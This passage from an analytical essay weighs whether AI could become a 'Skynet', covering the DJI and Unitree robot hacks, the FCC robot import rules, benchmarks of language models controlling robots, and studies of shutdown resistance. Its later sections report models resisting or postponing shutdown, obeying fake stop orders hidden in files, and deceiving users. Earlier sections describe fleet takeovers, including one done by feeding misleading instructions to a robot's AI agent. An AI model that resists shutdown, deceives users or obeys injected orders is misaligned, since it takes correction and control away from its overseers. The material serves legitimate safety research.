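The man who gained access to DJI's ROMO robot vacuums could watch live video from strangers' homes, listen through the microphones and see the floor plans the vacuums had drawn. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) adds that he could also see IP addresses, which roughly revealed where the homes were. TechSpot reported more than 10,000 devices, compared with the 7,000 in DroneXL's title. The larger count may include DJI's portable power stations, since the company has acknowledged that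 the same fault affected some of them.

DJI's account differs from Azdoufal's. The company maintains in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its own staff found the fault during a routine review in late January and that two outside researchers reported it afterwards. DJI later paid $30,000 for a single discovery to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed reporters the email about the payment.

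TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports that the main fault was on the servers, so DJI could repair it without owners having to do anything. By late February DJI had also fixed a weakness in the PIN code that protects the video. Azdoufal found further problems, one of them so serious that The Verge, which broke the story, withheld the details.

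The damage Azdoufal could have done was mostly to people's privacy. More importantly, DJI had built the central control itself, as makers of connected devices generally do, and he gained access to it by accident. TechSpot noted that a manufacturer, and potentially its employees, can have this kind of access all the time. TechRadar reported that another company had remotely disabled a customer's vacuum.

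#### Unitree's robots

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of four Unitree models, two four-legged robots and two humanoids. The flaw let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. An infected robot could also look for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. The researchers' published demonstration only made a robot restart. They said the flaw would allow a self-spreading army of robots, but they did not build one.

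The researchers contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris was especially worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing one of the affected models. He had tried to warn them before going public, and they ignored him.

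Bluetooth's short range limits how far this kind of attack can spread. Robots in one warehouse could infect each other, but a robot in Nottingham can't reach one in Seoul unless someone carries an infected machine there.

A second discovery removed that limit for Unitree's G1 humanoid. Qu, Xu and Xiao presented it in *Skynet Starter Kit* at an event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 with an internet connection. They also got control of a robot by feeding misleading instructions to its AI agent.

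Unitree's record on fixes is mixed. In April 2025, after researchers found a hidden way into an older robot dog, Unitree said its newer models had a more secure design and were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). That may be true, but the Bluetooth flaw five months later did affect the newer models.

Unitree has reportedly fixed the flaw in its cloud service. In August 2026, other researchers disclosed two new ways to break into the research version of the G1, and SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* found no public confirmation of an update that fixes them.

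NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a weakness in how Unitree protects its robots' updates. The weakness appeared to affect every robot the company was selling in February 2026. At that time, no one had publicly documented a way to install a harmful update on a robot without the owner noticing.

Both companies' cases show that one party can access a fleet of robots it doesn't own. Unlike in the argument's conclusion, people did all of this, and most of them were trying to get the security flaws fixed.

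### Washington's import restrictions

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Most electronic devices need the commission's approval before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it.

In its formal notice, the FCC (2026) passed on the security agencies' warning that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots" or use them to spy on Americans. The agencies' evidence included the DJI and Unitree flaws, which The Decoder describes without naming the brands.

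The rule applies to robots from any foreign country and to many simpler machines, though news reports presented it as a ban on Chinese humanoids and robot dogs. China is certainly the main target in practice. It has about 85 percent of the world market for humanoids, according to an estimate in AP's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, a robot qualifies if it moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds with its dock, and has a sensor, a network connection and software that controls it. Robot vacuums and lawnmowers therefore count. Cars, trains, fixed factory arms and drones don't, though the FCC had restricted drones separately in December 2025. On the day it listed the robots, the FCC also listed foreign-made power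 inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, partly because foreign firms might be able to switch them off remotely.

The restrictions let people keep using the robots they own and let shops keep selling models that already have approval, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). Those robots may also keep receiving software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

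The commission had little choice but to allow the updates, because cutting them off would have left every known flaw open. But the security agencies worry about the same channel that delivers the repairs. Sehgal, of the security company BreachLock, complained in ClearanceJobs' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Made Robots Over Security Risks* (2026) that robots already in American networks depend on the same updates and remote access as the ones the government had just blocked.

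Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, and by late October the government had granted one to at least seven companies, including the Swedish lawnmower maker Husqvarna. According to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026), applicants must provide details of their ownership and supply chains and a plan to move production to the United States. The Verge's reporters, whom The Decoder cites, found no questions about the robot's security in the process. The rule also would not block a poorly secured robot made in the United States.

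The restrictions are good evidence that a government takes remote command of robots seriously, but not that the robots were about to act together. Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026) reported that Chinese humanoids and robot dogs in the United States were used almost solely for entertainment and research, and American robot makers had lobbied for months for protection from Chinese competition.

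### Rival fleets and common suppliers

A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the idea that these devices are becoming one system. Azdoufal reached thousands of DJI devices but none from Roborock or Ecovacs, two of DJI's larger competitors in vacuums. An attack using the Bluetooth flaw could spread from one Unitree robot to another, but not to another company's robots. Each manufacturer has its own servers, accounts and command format, and does not want to share them.

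Phones mostly run on Apple's or Google's operating system, and Huawei runs a third in China. Governments are also adding barriers between systems, as the American restrictions show. On this view, the machines of 2026 belong to many separate systems run by competing companies.

The same few companies often supply rival brands, which is the usual reply to the claim that the brands' systems are separate. How much this proves depends on what the companies supply.

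Shared chips are the weakest evidence that phones, robots and recognition systems are becoming one system. Nvidia's small Jetson computers are in robots from many companies, and Unitree recently became an Nvidia partner, but selling a company a chip doesn't normally let the seller control the robot. A chip used in many robots could still give them all the same flaw or backdoor, and American regulators have begun to act on that possibility.

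Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused approval to some products that contain processing chips from companies on its Covered List, whoever makes the product. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that by early November the FCC had kept two products off the market because of chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that also designs phone processors.

A developer's control over the robots that use its model depends on where the model runs. If a manufacturer downloads the model and installs it on its robots, the developer can't change those copies afterwards or use them to give the robots orders, though all of them may share a flaw from the original. If the model runs on the developer's computers and the robots connect to it over the internet, the developer can change the behaviour of every robot that uses it at once, across all brands. Gemini Robotics already runs part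 of its model in the cloud. The trend towards smaller models that fit on the robot would reduce this kind of central control.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out well over half of the world's cloud computing, and a failure at one of them can stop many unrelated firms' products from working. Directing a manufacturer's robots would be harder than stopping them, because somebody inside the cloud company would also need that manufacturer's credentials and knowledge of its commands.

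The American and Chinese robot industries overlap even as their governments pull them apart. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese-made robots. A government could also order all the manufacturers on its territory to hand over their fleets, though the combined fleet would then be under human control.

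### How much command the argument needs

The Skynet argument depends on phones, robots and recognition systems being under shared command. The sharing of parts among them is almost complete, but it does little beyond lowering costs. The sharing of models is well advanced in research and at an earlier stage in products. It matters because a system that takes over many different machines would be far more dangerous if one model could run them all.

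Shared command is routine within a company's fleet but rare between companies. None of the attacks on DJI or Unitree spread from one manufacturer's machines to another's. Control could plausibly extend across manufacturers in three ways: through a cloud-hosted model that many brands depend on, through phone agents that use their owners' apps, or through an attacker who patiently breaks into one fleet after another. The first two exist on a small scale. The third would require skill, but the systems would not have to converge.

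The sceptics are therefore right that the world's phones, robots and cameras are not becoming one machine. But a Skynet would not need all of them. The attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach in RAND's scenario would need perhaps four or five fleets, and a single company with a hundred thousand driverless cars would already have all those vehicles under one command.

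## Whether the combination is competent in the physical world

One company may be able to command a hundred thousand machines, but its commands will achieve little unless the system issuing them can handle real objects and places. The argument assumes it can, and much of the objection that integration is slow concerns this assumption.

### Joining devices does not make them intelligent

Smartphones give good reason to doubt the claim, made in some popular versions of the argument, that intelligence appears by itself once enough devices are connected. They combine cameras, microphones, motion sensors, satellite positioning and several radios, and nearly twenty years of adding more of these have not given them goals or the ability to plan. Some phones can now hold a conversation because their makers added a language model that developers had trained elsewhere, mostly on text.

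The models became general through that training and were only later given robot bodies. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody trains language models to be robots, yet Google and the humanoid robot maker Figure now use them to plan their robots' actions.

Some roboticists have long held that intelligence needs a body. Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system must be grounded in the physical world. Language models have since done a great deal of mental work without that grounding, but their trouble with real objects suggests that he was partly right.

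Connecting vacuum cleaners to door locks won't create a mind. The argument from convergence doesn't depend on that happening, because a general model can do the planning for machines that already exist. It does require the model to be good at that planning.

### The robot dog and the beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and gave each team a four-legged robot. One team could use Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make its robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team had written, and finally with nobody steering.

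In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), a team with Claude completed seven of eight robot tasks, and a team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. This was one experiment with eight people who all normally used Claude every day, so the team without it may have struggled more than people used to working without it.

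Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Four of these tasks had taken the team without Claude 361 minutes and the team with Claude 181 minutes. Opus 4.7 completed them in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, with about a tenth as much code as Claude's team had written. The model that the team used in 2025 could not connect to the robot on its own. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve Claude at robotics in the meantime, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to the general scaling of its models.

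Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it all the way back. People using a handheld controller had brought the ball back after some practice.

The tasks that took Opus 4.7 minutes were mostly programming tasks that happened to involve a robot. Bringing back the ball, by contrast, required watching where it rolled after each push and adjusting the next push. The difficulty with the ball is probably not a permanent limit, since a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetches it, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and some extra software.

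How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on the interface between them. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, had several models move a simulated robot arm directly, one small motion at a time. The models completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. They did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model already trained to move the arm. Even then, the pair usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, although the best supervisors came close to matching it and helped with some tasks it could not do by itself.

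The direct-control results are a best case, because the experimenters paused the simulation while the model computed. In real time, a language model would produce one correction every few seconds, but keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 corrections a second. Even with the pauses, no model got a simulated humanoid up off the floor.

### Passing the butter and following a person

Sharrock and colleagues, at the company Andon Labs, tested how well language models plan when movement is easy. They used a small wheeled robot with no arms and gave each model ready-made functions for driving, reading a map, taking photographs and sending messages. The six tasks were parts of a butter delivery, such as finding the packages by the door, working out which one contained the butter and taking it to someone. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people then drove the same robot through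 a web page with the same functions, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

The people succeeded 95 percent of the time on average. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts, or 40 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37 percent and GPT-5 scored 30 percent. A version of Gemini that Google had trained further for robots scored 27 percent.

Many of the failures had little to do with movement. In one task, the robot was supposed to notice that the customer had left the place marked on the map and ask where they were, but no model did this in any attempt. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove off six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Opus 4.1 turned back and forth to get a better look at the packages until it lost track of where it was. In another case, the robot approached some stairs to photograph them for a warning and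 went over the edge.

Those models all date from 2025. Andon Labs has since tested newer ones on a machine that is harder to control, a drone that has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* splits the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on that map, flying between rooms, recognising the person from a photograph, and following them. The baseline was a set of programs that Andon's staff had written with the help of AI coding tools.

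Claude Fable 5 was the best of 15 models. In ten simulated attempts, it reached the standard at least once on four of the five parts, but its average attempt reached it on only three. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's own program did. But it could not get from room to room because its map was wrong, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Of these experiments, the drone comes closest to the combination that worries people, because a general model connected a recognition system to a moving machine. Recognition and pursuit worked best, two of the abilities Jeff Leek thought an autonomous weapon would need. But the conditions were easy, with one office, a few people and a slow drone.

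### Gripping, stacking and plugging in

Robots are much worse at handling objects. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on the same 500 demonstrations of ten tabletop tasks and tested them on a robot arm that costs about $200. The best was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence. It succeeded in 54 percent of attempts at familiar tasks, and in 35 percent when the objects had new colours or shapes or when it had to repeat an action a different number of times than in training.

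The models handled bread and towels fairly well because these tolerate a poor grip, but hard blocks slipped. When told to shake the pepper twice, the models kept shaking. Huang and colleagues ran only five attempts per task, so their percentages are rough. The true figure for familiar tasks could easily be from 40 to 68 percent.

The same model, π0.5, did far worse on a harder test. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 18 tasks on real two-armed robots, with ten attempts at each. π0.5 was again the best, but it succeeded only 12.8 percent of the time. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts and never plugged in a charger. In a separate set of simulated tasks, changing the background, lighting and clutter cut the leading model's score by 93 percent.

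Experts operating the same robots remotely succeeded at every attempt. Each had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so an ordinary owner would not match them, but their success shows that the motors and grippers are good enough for these tasks. The robots lack a model that can control them as well as a person does, and a manufacturer could deliver one to existing robots in a software update.

Results in simulated tests are similar. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed 28 percent of 120 jobs that involved picking things up and putting them somewhere, and 13.5 percent of the complex ones.

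General knowledge helps with unfamiliar objects. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated test with two-armed robots. The robot model π0.5 averaged 49 percent, but fell to 19 percent with kinds of object missing from its training examples. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a language model that they had not trained on the test's robot demonstrations, averaged 43 percent and scored 52 percent with the new kinds of object. π0.5 was better at movement, while GPT-6.1 Sol was poor at passing things from one hand to the other and at moving hinged or sliding parts. An obvious next step is to combine them, though the supervision experiment by Berman and colleagues suggests that much can still be lost between the two models.

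Results like these are less impressive than the videos robot companies publish. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, warn that typical robot tests use fewer than 15 attempts per task and only a few variations of the scene, which can inflate the reported performance. Moving the camera or the object slightly often makes a model fail.

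### Why hands lag behind language

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Someone reading 240 words a minute without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or nearly 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is a realistic amount of training text.

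Nothing like this exists for movement, because people don't record the forces in their fingers when they open a jar. Robot developers mostly have to make the data themselves by having people steer robots, and an hour of steering gives an hour of data. Plenty of videos show people using their hands, but they don't show how hard people are pressing, and recovering the exact position of each finger in three dimensions is difficult. Simulation has worked well for walking and acrobatics, but Goldberg considers it much less useful for handling objects.

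Contact physics is part of the problem. A small error in a gripper's position hardly matters until it touches a block, but then an error of a millimetre can determine whether the block stays in the grip, tips over or shoots out sideways. A robot trained in a simulator that gets the friction slightly wrong will learn a grip that fails on a real table.

Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, thinks the most important thing robots lack is touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to teach humanoids by showing them video of people at work. In an experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He argues that machines learned to recognise speech and images only after engineers had spent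 decades working out how to capture sound and pictures well, and that no comparable tradition exists for touch. He expects most of the money now going into humanoid dexterity to be wasted.

In the test by Chen and colleagues, the operators succeeded every time without touching the objects directly, so live touch may be unnecessary for tasks of that difficulty. But the operators had spent their whole lives touching things, and they knew roughly how a mug would behave before the gripper reached it. Their success does not show that a model could learn the same thing from pictures.

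Errors also multiply over a long task. If a robot gets each step right with probability $p$, and a task has $n$ steps that all have to succeed, the chance of finishing is

$$P = p^n$$

A robot that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. If the robot noticed every mistake and could retry the step once, its reliability per step would rise from 99 to 99.99 percent, and it would finish the task about 99 percent of the time. People correct mistakes this way with barely a thought, as when they pick up a dropped spoon. But in a simulated task with a key, Chen and colleagues found that many models failed to pass the key from one hand to the other or to line it up, then made the inserting movement anyway.

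The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that write software, but they can recover from errors more easily. A robot can't undo dropping an egg, but a program that crashes usually produces an error message, and the agent can fix the fault and run the program again.

### Scale, simulation and video

People who expect rapid progress in robotics generally accept that the data gap exists. They disagree about how long it will last.

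Some of them are collecting more data. The startup Generalist AI announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world object handling and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The 270,000 hours equal about 31 years of continuous work, or 0.03 percent of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Robots may not need that many years, because a second of camera images and joint movements contains much more information than a second of reading, but nobody knows. Robots at work could also record data, and 100,000 of them working around the clock would gather 100,000 years of it in one year.

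Others rely on simulation. Nvidia reported in March 2025 that it had generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours, and that adding them to real data improved its GR00T N1 model by 40 percent. Figure said in September 2025 that its humanoid had learned to navigate cluttered homes using only video of people. If that result holds up, it supports learning from video, but it doesn't address Brooks's objection, which concerns hands. All of these are the companies' claims about their own products.

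More robot data doesn't always help. Wilcox and colleagues compared two models of the same design, one of which had first trained on a large collection of robot recordings. That model was clearly better with one arm, scoring 32 percent to the other's 23 percent, but no better with two arms, even though its training had included similar two-armed robots.

Goldberg himself thinks the gap will close, but more slowly, as robots collect data while earning money. Engineers can first use conventional methods to make the robots good enough for a particular job, such as sorting parcels.

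### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most general form of the argument from slow integration. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control.

Their argument depends on separating four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then rearrange their work to benefit from them. A breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

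Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. Similarly, makers of driverless cars could expand only as fast as they could show that the cars were safe, so they gathered experience slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into test scores, since a model can pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job.

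They apply the same reasoning to a machine that turns on people. Nobody would put an AI in charge of something important before it had worked reliably on less important things. If a system pursued its instructions in a destructive way, people would probably find out early, while it could still do little damage.

Much of the evidence on robots fits their view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that most robot demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one setting, and it says the main bottleneck is that robots fail to carry skills over to new settings. It also finds that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though working 20 hours a day can make up for some of that. Anthropic has built an index of how well robots can do the tasks in American jobs. According to a summary by Anthropic and Andon Labs, robots can already do three quarters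 of the physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are competitive on cost for only 0.3 percent of them.

### Different speeds for software and robots

In software, events in 2026 have weakened the case for slow integration. Anthropic and Andon Labs recall that people at first individually approved nearly every action a coding agent took, but after only a few months were letting agents carry out long tasks with little intervention. The Anthropic red team that ran the robot dog experiment of Ilie and colleagues also reported the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. This progress in capability is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since they never claimed that capabilities would stop improving.

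This is a seller's description of its own market, and programming is an especially easy case because programmers can test the results immediately. Still, electricity is a poor comparison for a product that people can start using the day it comes out, without rebuilding a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for robots. A success rate of 12.8 percent on tasks that skilled operators never fail is far too low for a home or a hospital. The parts of robotics that consist of writing software, such as connecting to an unfamiliar machine or building a face detector, have improved as fast as other software, but robots' ability to handle objects has not kept up. Drone control lies in between. On Andon Labs' drone test, the best models' average attempt trails their best attempts by about six months.

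Slow adoption protects people only if robots become competent before they spread. A hospital that buys a robot to carry laundry is making the kind of cautious decision Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But if thousands of hospitals do the same, and two years later an update lets those robots use tools, the slow stage will already be over when the dangerous ability arrives. Chen and colleagues found that people scored perfectly and models scored poorly on identical hardware, which makes this order of events quite plausible. The update would still have to be much better than anything researchers have tested so far.

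Attacks also require less reliability than jobs do. A household robot that breaks a plate every day is a commercial failure, but an attack with a thousand drones can succeed even if most of them fail. If each drone had a 37 percent chance of completing its part, about 370 would succeed. The attacker can rely on that estimate only if the drones fail for different reasons. If they all run the same model, and it misclassifies a certain kind of wall as a doorway, every drone that tries to fly through such a wall will crash.

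Vehicles and drones are a more immediate concern than humanoids because they can do damage without hands. In RAND's scenario for the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, driverless cars block a highway just by stopping in the right place, and vans carrying explosives have to navigate to the tanks. Loading the explosives into the vans requires handling objects, and judging by the evidence from 2026, an AI would need people to do that.

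## Whether such a system would act against its operators

An AI that could send vans to the port of Los Angeles would still need a reason to do so against its operators' wishes. In the films, Skynet turns on its operators because they are trying to switch it off. Researchers who take the danger seriously argue that an AI could have a similar reason without fear, hatred or consciousness, as long as it had a goal and enough skill at planning.

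### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so if it plans well enough to take this into account, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Staying on is then an *instrumental goal*, which an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal.

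Steve Omohundro, another computer scientist, had made the same point in 2008 about a chess-playing robot. He wrote that without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes his claim that some instrumental goals improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

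Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, worked out conditions under which the reasoning holds. His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. Suppose the chance of a press is $g$ if the agent leaves the button alone and a smaller $f$ if it interferes. Let $U$ be the value the agent places on carrying on, $P$ the value it places on being shut down, and $c$ whatever interfering costs it. In this simplified form, the agent does better by interfering when

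$$(g - f)(U - P) > c$$

If carrying on is worth $U = 1$ to the coffee robot and being switched off is worth $P = 0$, then interfering to cut the chance of being switched off from 10 percent to 1 percent is worth 0.09. The robot will interfere if doing so has no downside. The same holds for any agent that prefers carrying on, whether its goal is to fetch coffee, win at chess or cure malaria. An agent that preferred being off would be useless because it would press the off button itself.

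Thornley's proof assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has meddled with the button, apart from the consequences, so it sets $c$ at zero. Much of the disagreement is about whether $c$ would actually be zero.

### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else. In his view, people want to dominate each other because natural selection shaped them in competition, and nothing similar shapes a machine. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made much the same argument in 2019. Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that people who fear malevolent AI confuse real progress in narrow abilities with the far harder problem of building a machine that has its own intentions.

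These are good replies to the claim that an intelligent machine must seek power over people. They do not apply to the coffee robot, which has no ambition and stops people from switching it off only because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

LeCun answered Russell directly in a 2019 online exchange. He thought it would take remarkable stupidity to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards in the objective itself. In terms of the formula, he expected engineers to make $c$ large.

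Thorstad similarly argues that an agent may have many goals, one of which may be respect for what people want. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the ground but drops it when told to. He adds that a catastrophe that destroyed humanity would interfere with many goals, so concluding that an agent would risk one requires strong further assumptions about its goals. A robot meant to serve coffee, for instance, could not do so if there were no people left to drink it. This second argument is weaker against a Skynet-style outcome, which could destroy one city and still leave many people elsewhere for the robot to serve.

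Russell's side therefore has to show that real systems plan well enough to notice when an off switch is in their way, and that ordinary training leaves them too willing to interfere with it. The critics have to show that developers can make a system respect its limits even in situations nobody foresaw, and neither side can prove its case by discussing what intelligence is.

### The robot dog and the shutdown dispute

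Palisade Research, an organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, tested the idea on a robot dog. In its *Technical Report*, a language model controlled the dog, saw through its camera and had orders to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would switch the robot off at its next action. The model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials.

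Ten trials are too few to show whether the physical robot behaved better, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent. Explicitly telling the model to allow the shutdown made resistance less common, but it still resisted in some simulated trials. The dog could do no harm, and patrolling a room is a harmless goal, reasonably comparable to fetching coffee.

The robot test followed a larger study without robots, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the same organisation published in a journal in 2026. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and kept answering between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

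The models had been instructed to finish the problems, which could explain why they resisted shutdown, so Schlatter and colleagues added a sentence telling them to allow it. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 reached 2 percent only after the researchers told it that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad concludes that the problem lies largely with one model out of 13, and that the results from the rest are closer to evidence against widespread resistance.

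Where the instruction appears matters. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, placing the instruction in the standing text that developers write for a model. The model still resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23 percent in the original experiment with the same model and placement.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning it wrote before acting. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task, or at least save its work. It also often wrote that getting past the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

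They then rewrote the instructions to state clearly that shutdown took priority and to explain how to comply. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when they told it that a newer model would replace it and that its machine would be wiped, which ought to provoke any survival instinct. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. When the shutdown order came after the maths was finished, all three models obeyed every time.

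Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this accident risk. Unclear orders can cause harm that neither the user nor the model intended, whereas a misaligned model would pursue its own agenda. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

Palisade's team accepted most of this. They said they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and they agreed that the models were mainly trying to complete a task. But they pointed out that a similar instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that researchers can always find a wording that removes one particular behaviour, and that finding it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

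In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the instrumental reasoning people have worried about for years, and that the models merely gave more weight to explicit orders. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about a single task without a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency.

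Both can be right, but the reader has the better reading of the original argument. Russell's robot has no general love of existence either.

### Newer models and verified orders

An agent told to stop in the middle of its work has no easy way of knowing whether the order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an order to stop into recordings of agents working on software, and let each of seven newer models verify a digital signature before deciding what to do. They ran 63,000 tests, varying the task, the wording and the moment of interruption.

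The models failed to stop 0.8 percent of the time on one set of programming problems, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost always stopped, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed to stop in 11.7 percent of the command-line tasks.

Most of these failures did not resemble sabotage. On the programming and command-line tasks, models that failed usually kept issuing commands as if the shutdown order had not arrived. In the developers' sessions, nearly a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Others confirmed that the order was genuine and still put their work first. Kimi K3 delayed one shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

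Without the signature check, Fable 5's failures on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23 percent and Qwen's to 47.5 percent. Some of that is caution that an operator would want, because a saboteur can stop an agent that obeys everyone as easily as its operators can. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that the agents had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

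Task completion may not explain all disobedience. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. A model that refuses its assigned task isn't doing so to complete that task. It may be imitating loyalty from human writing, but that would still be a reason to disobey that its developers didn't intend.

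All of these tests are artificial, and models sometimes recognise them as tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged the evidence for both loss of control and self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. No study did well on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that anyone could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. They also suspect that their sample favours striking results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention.

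### The attack on Hugging Face

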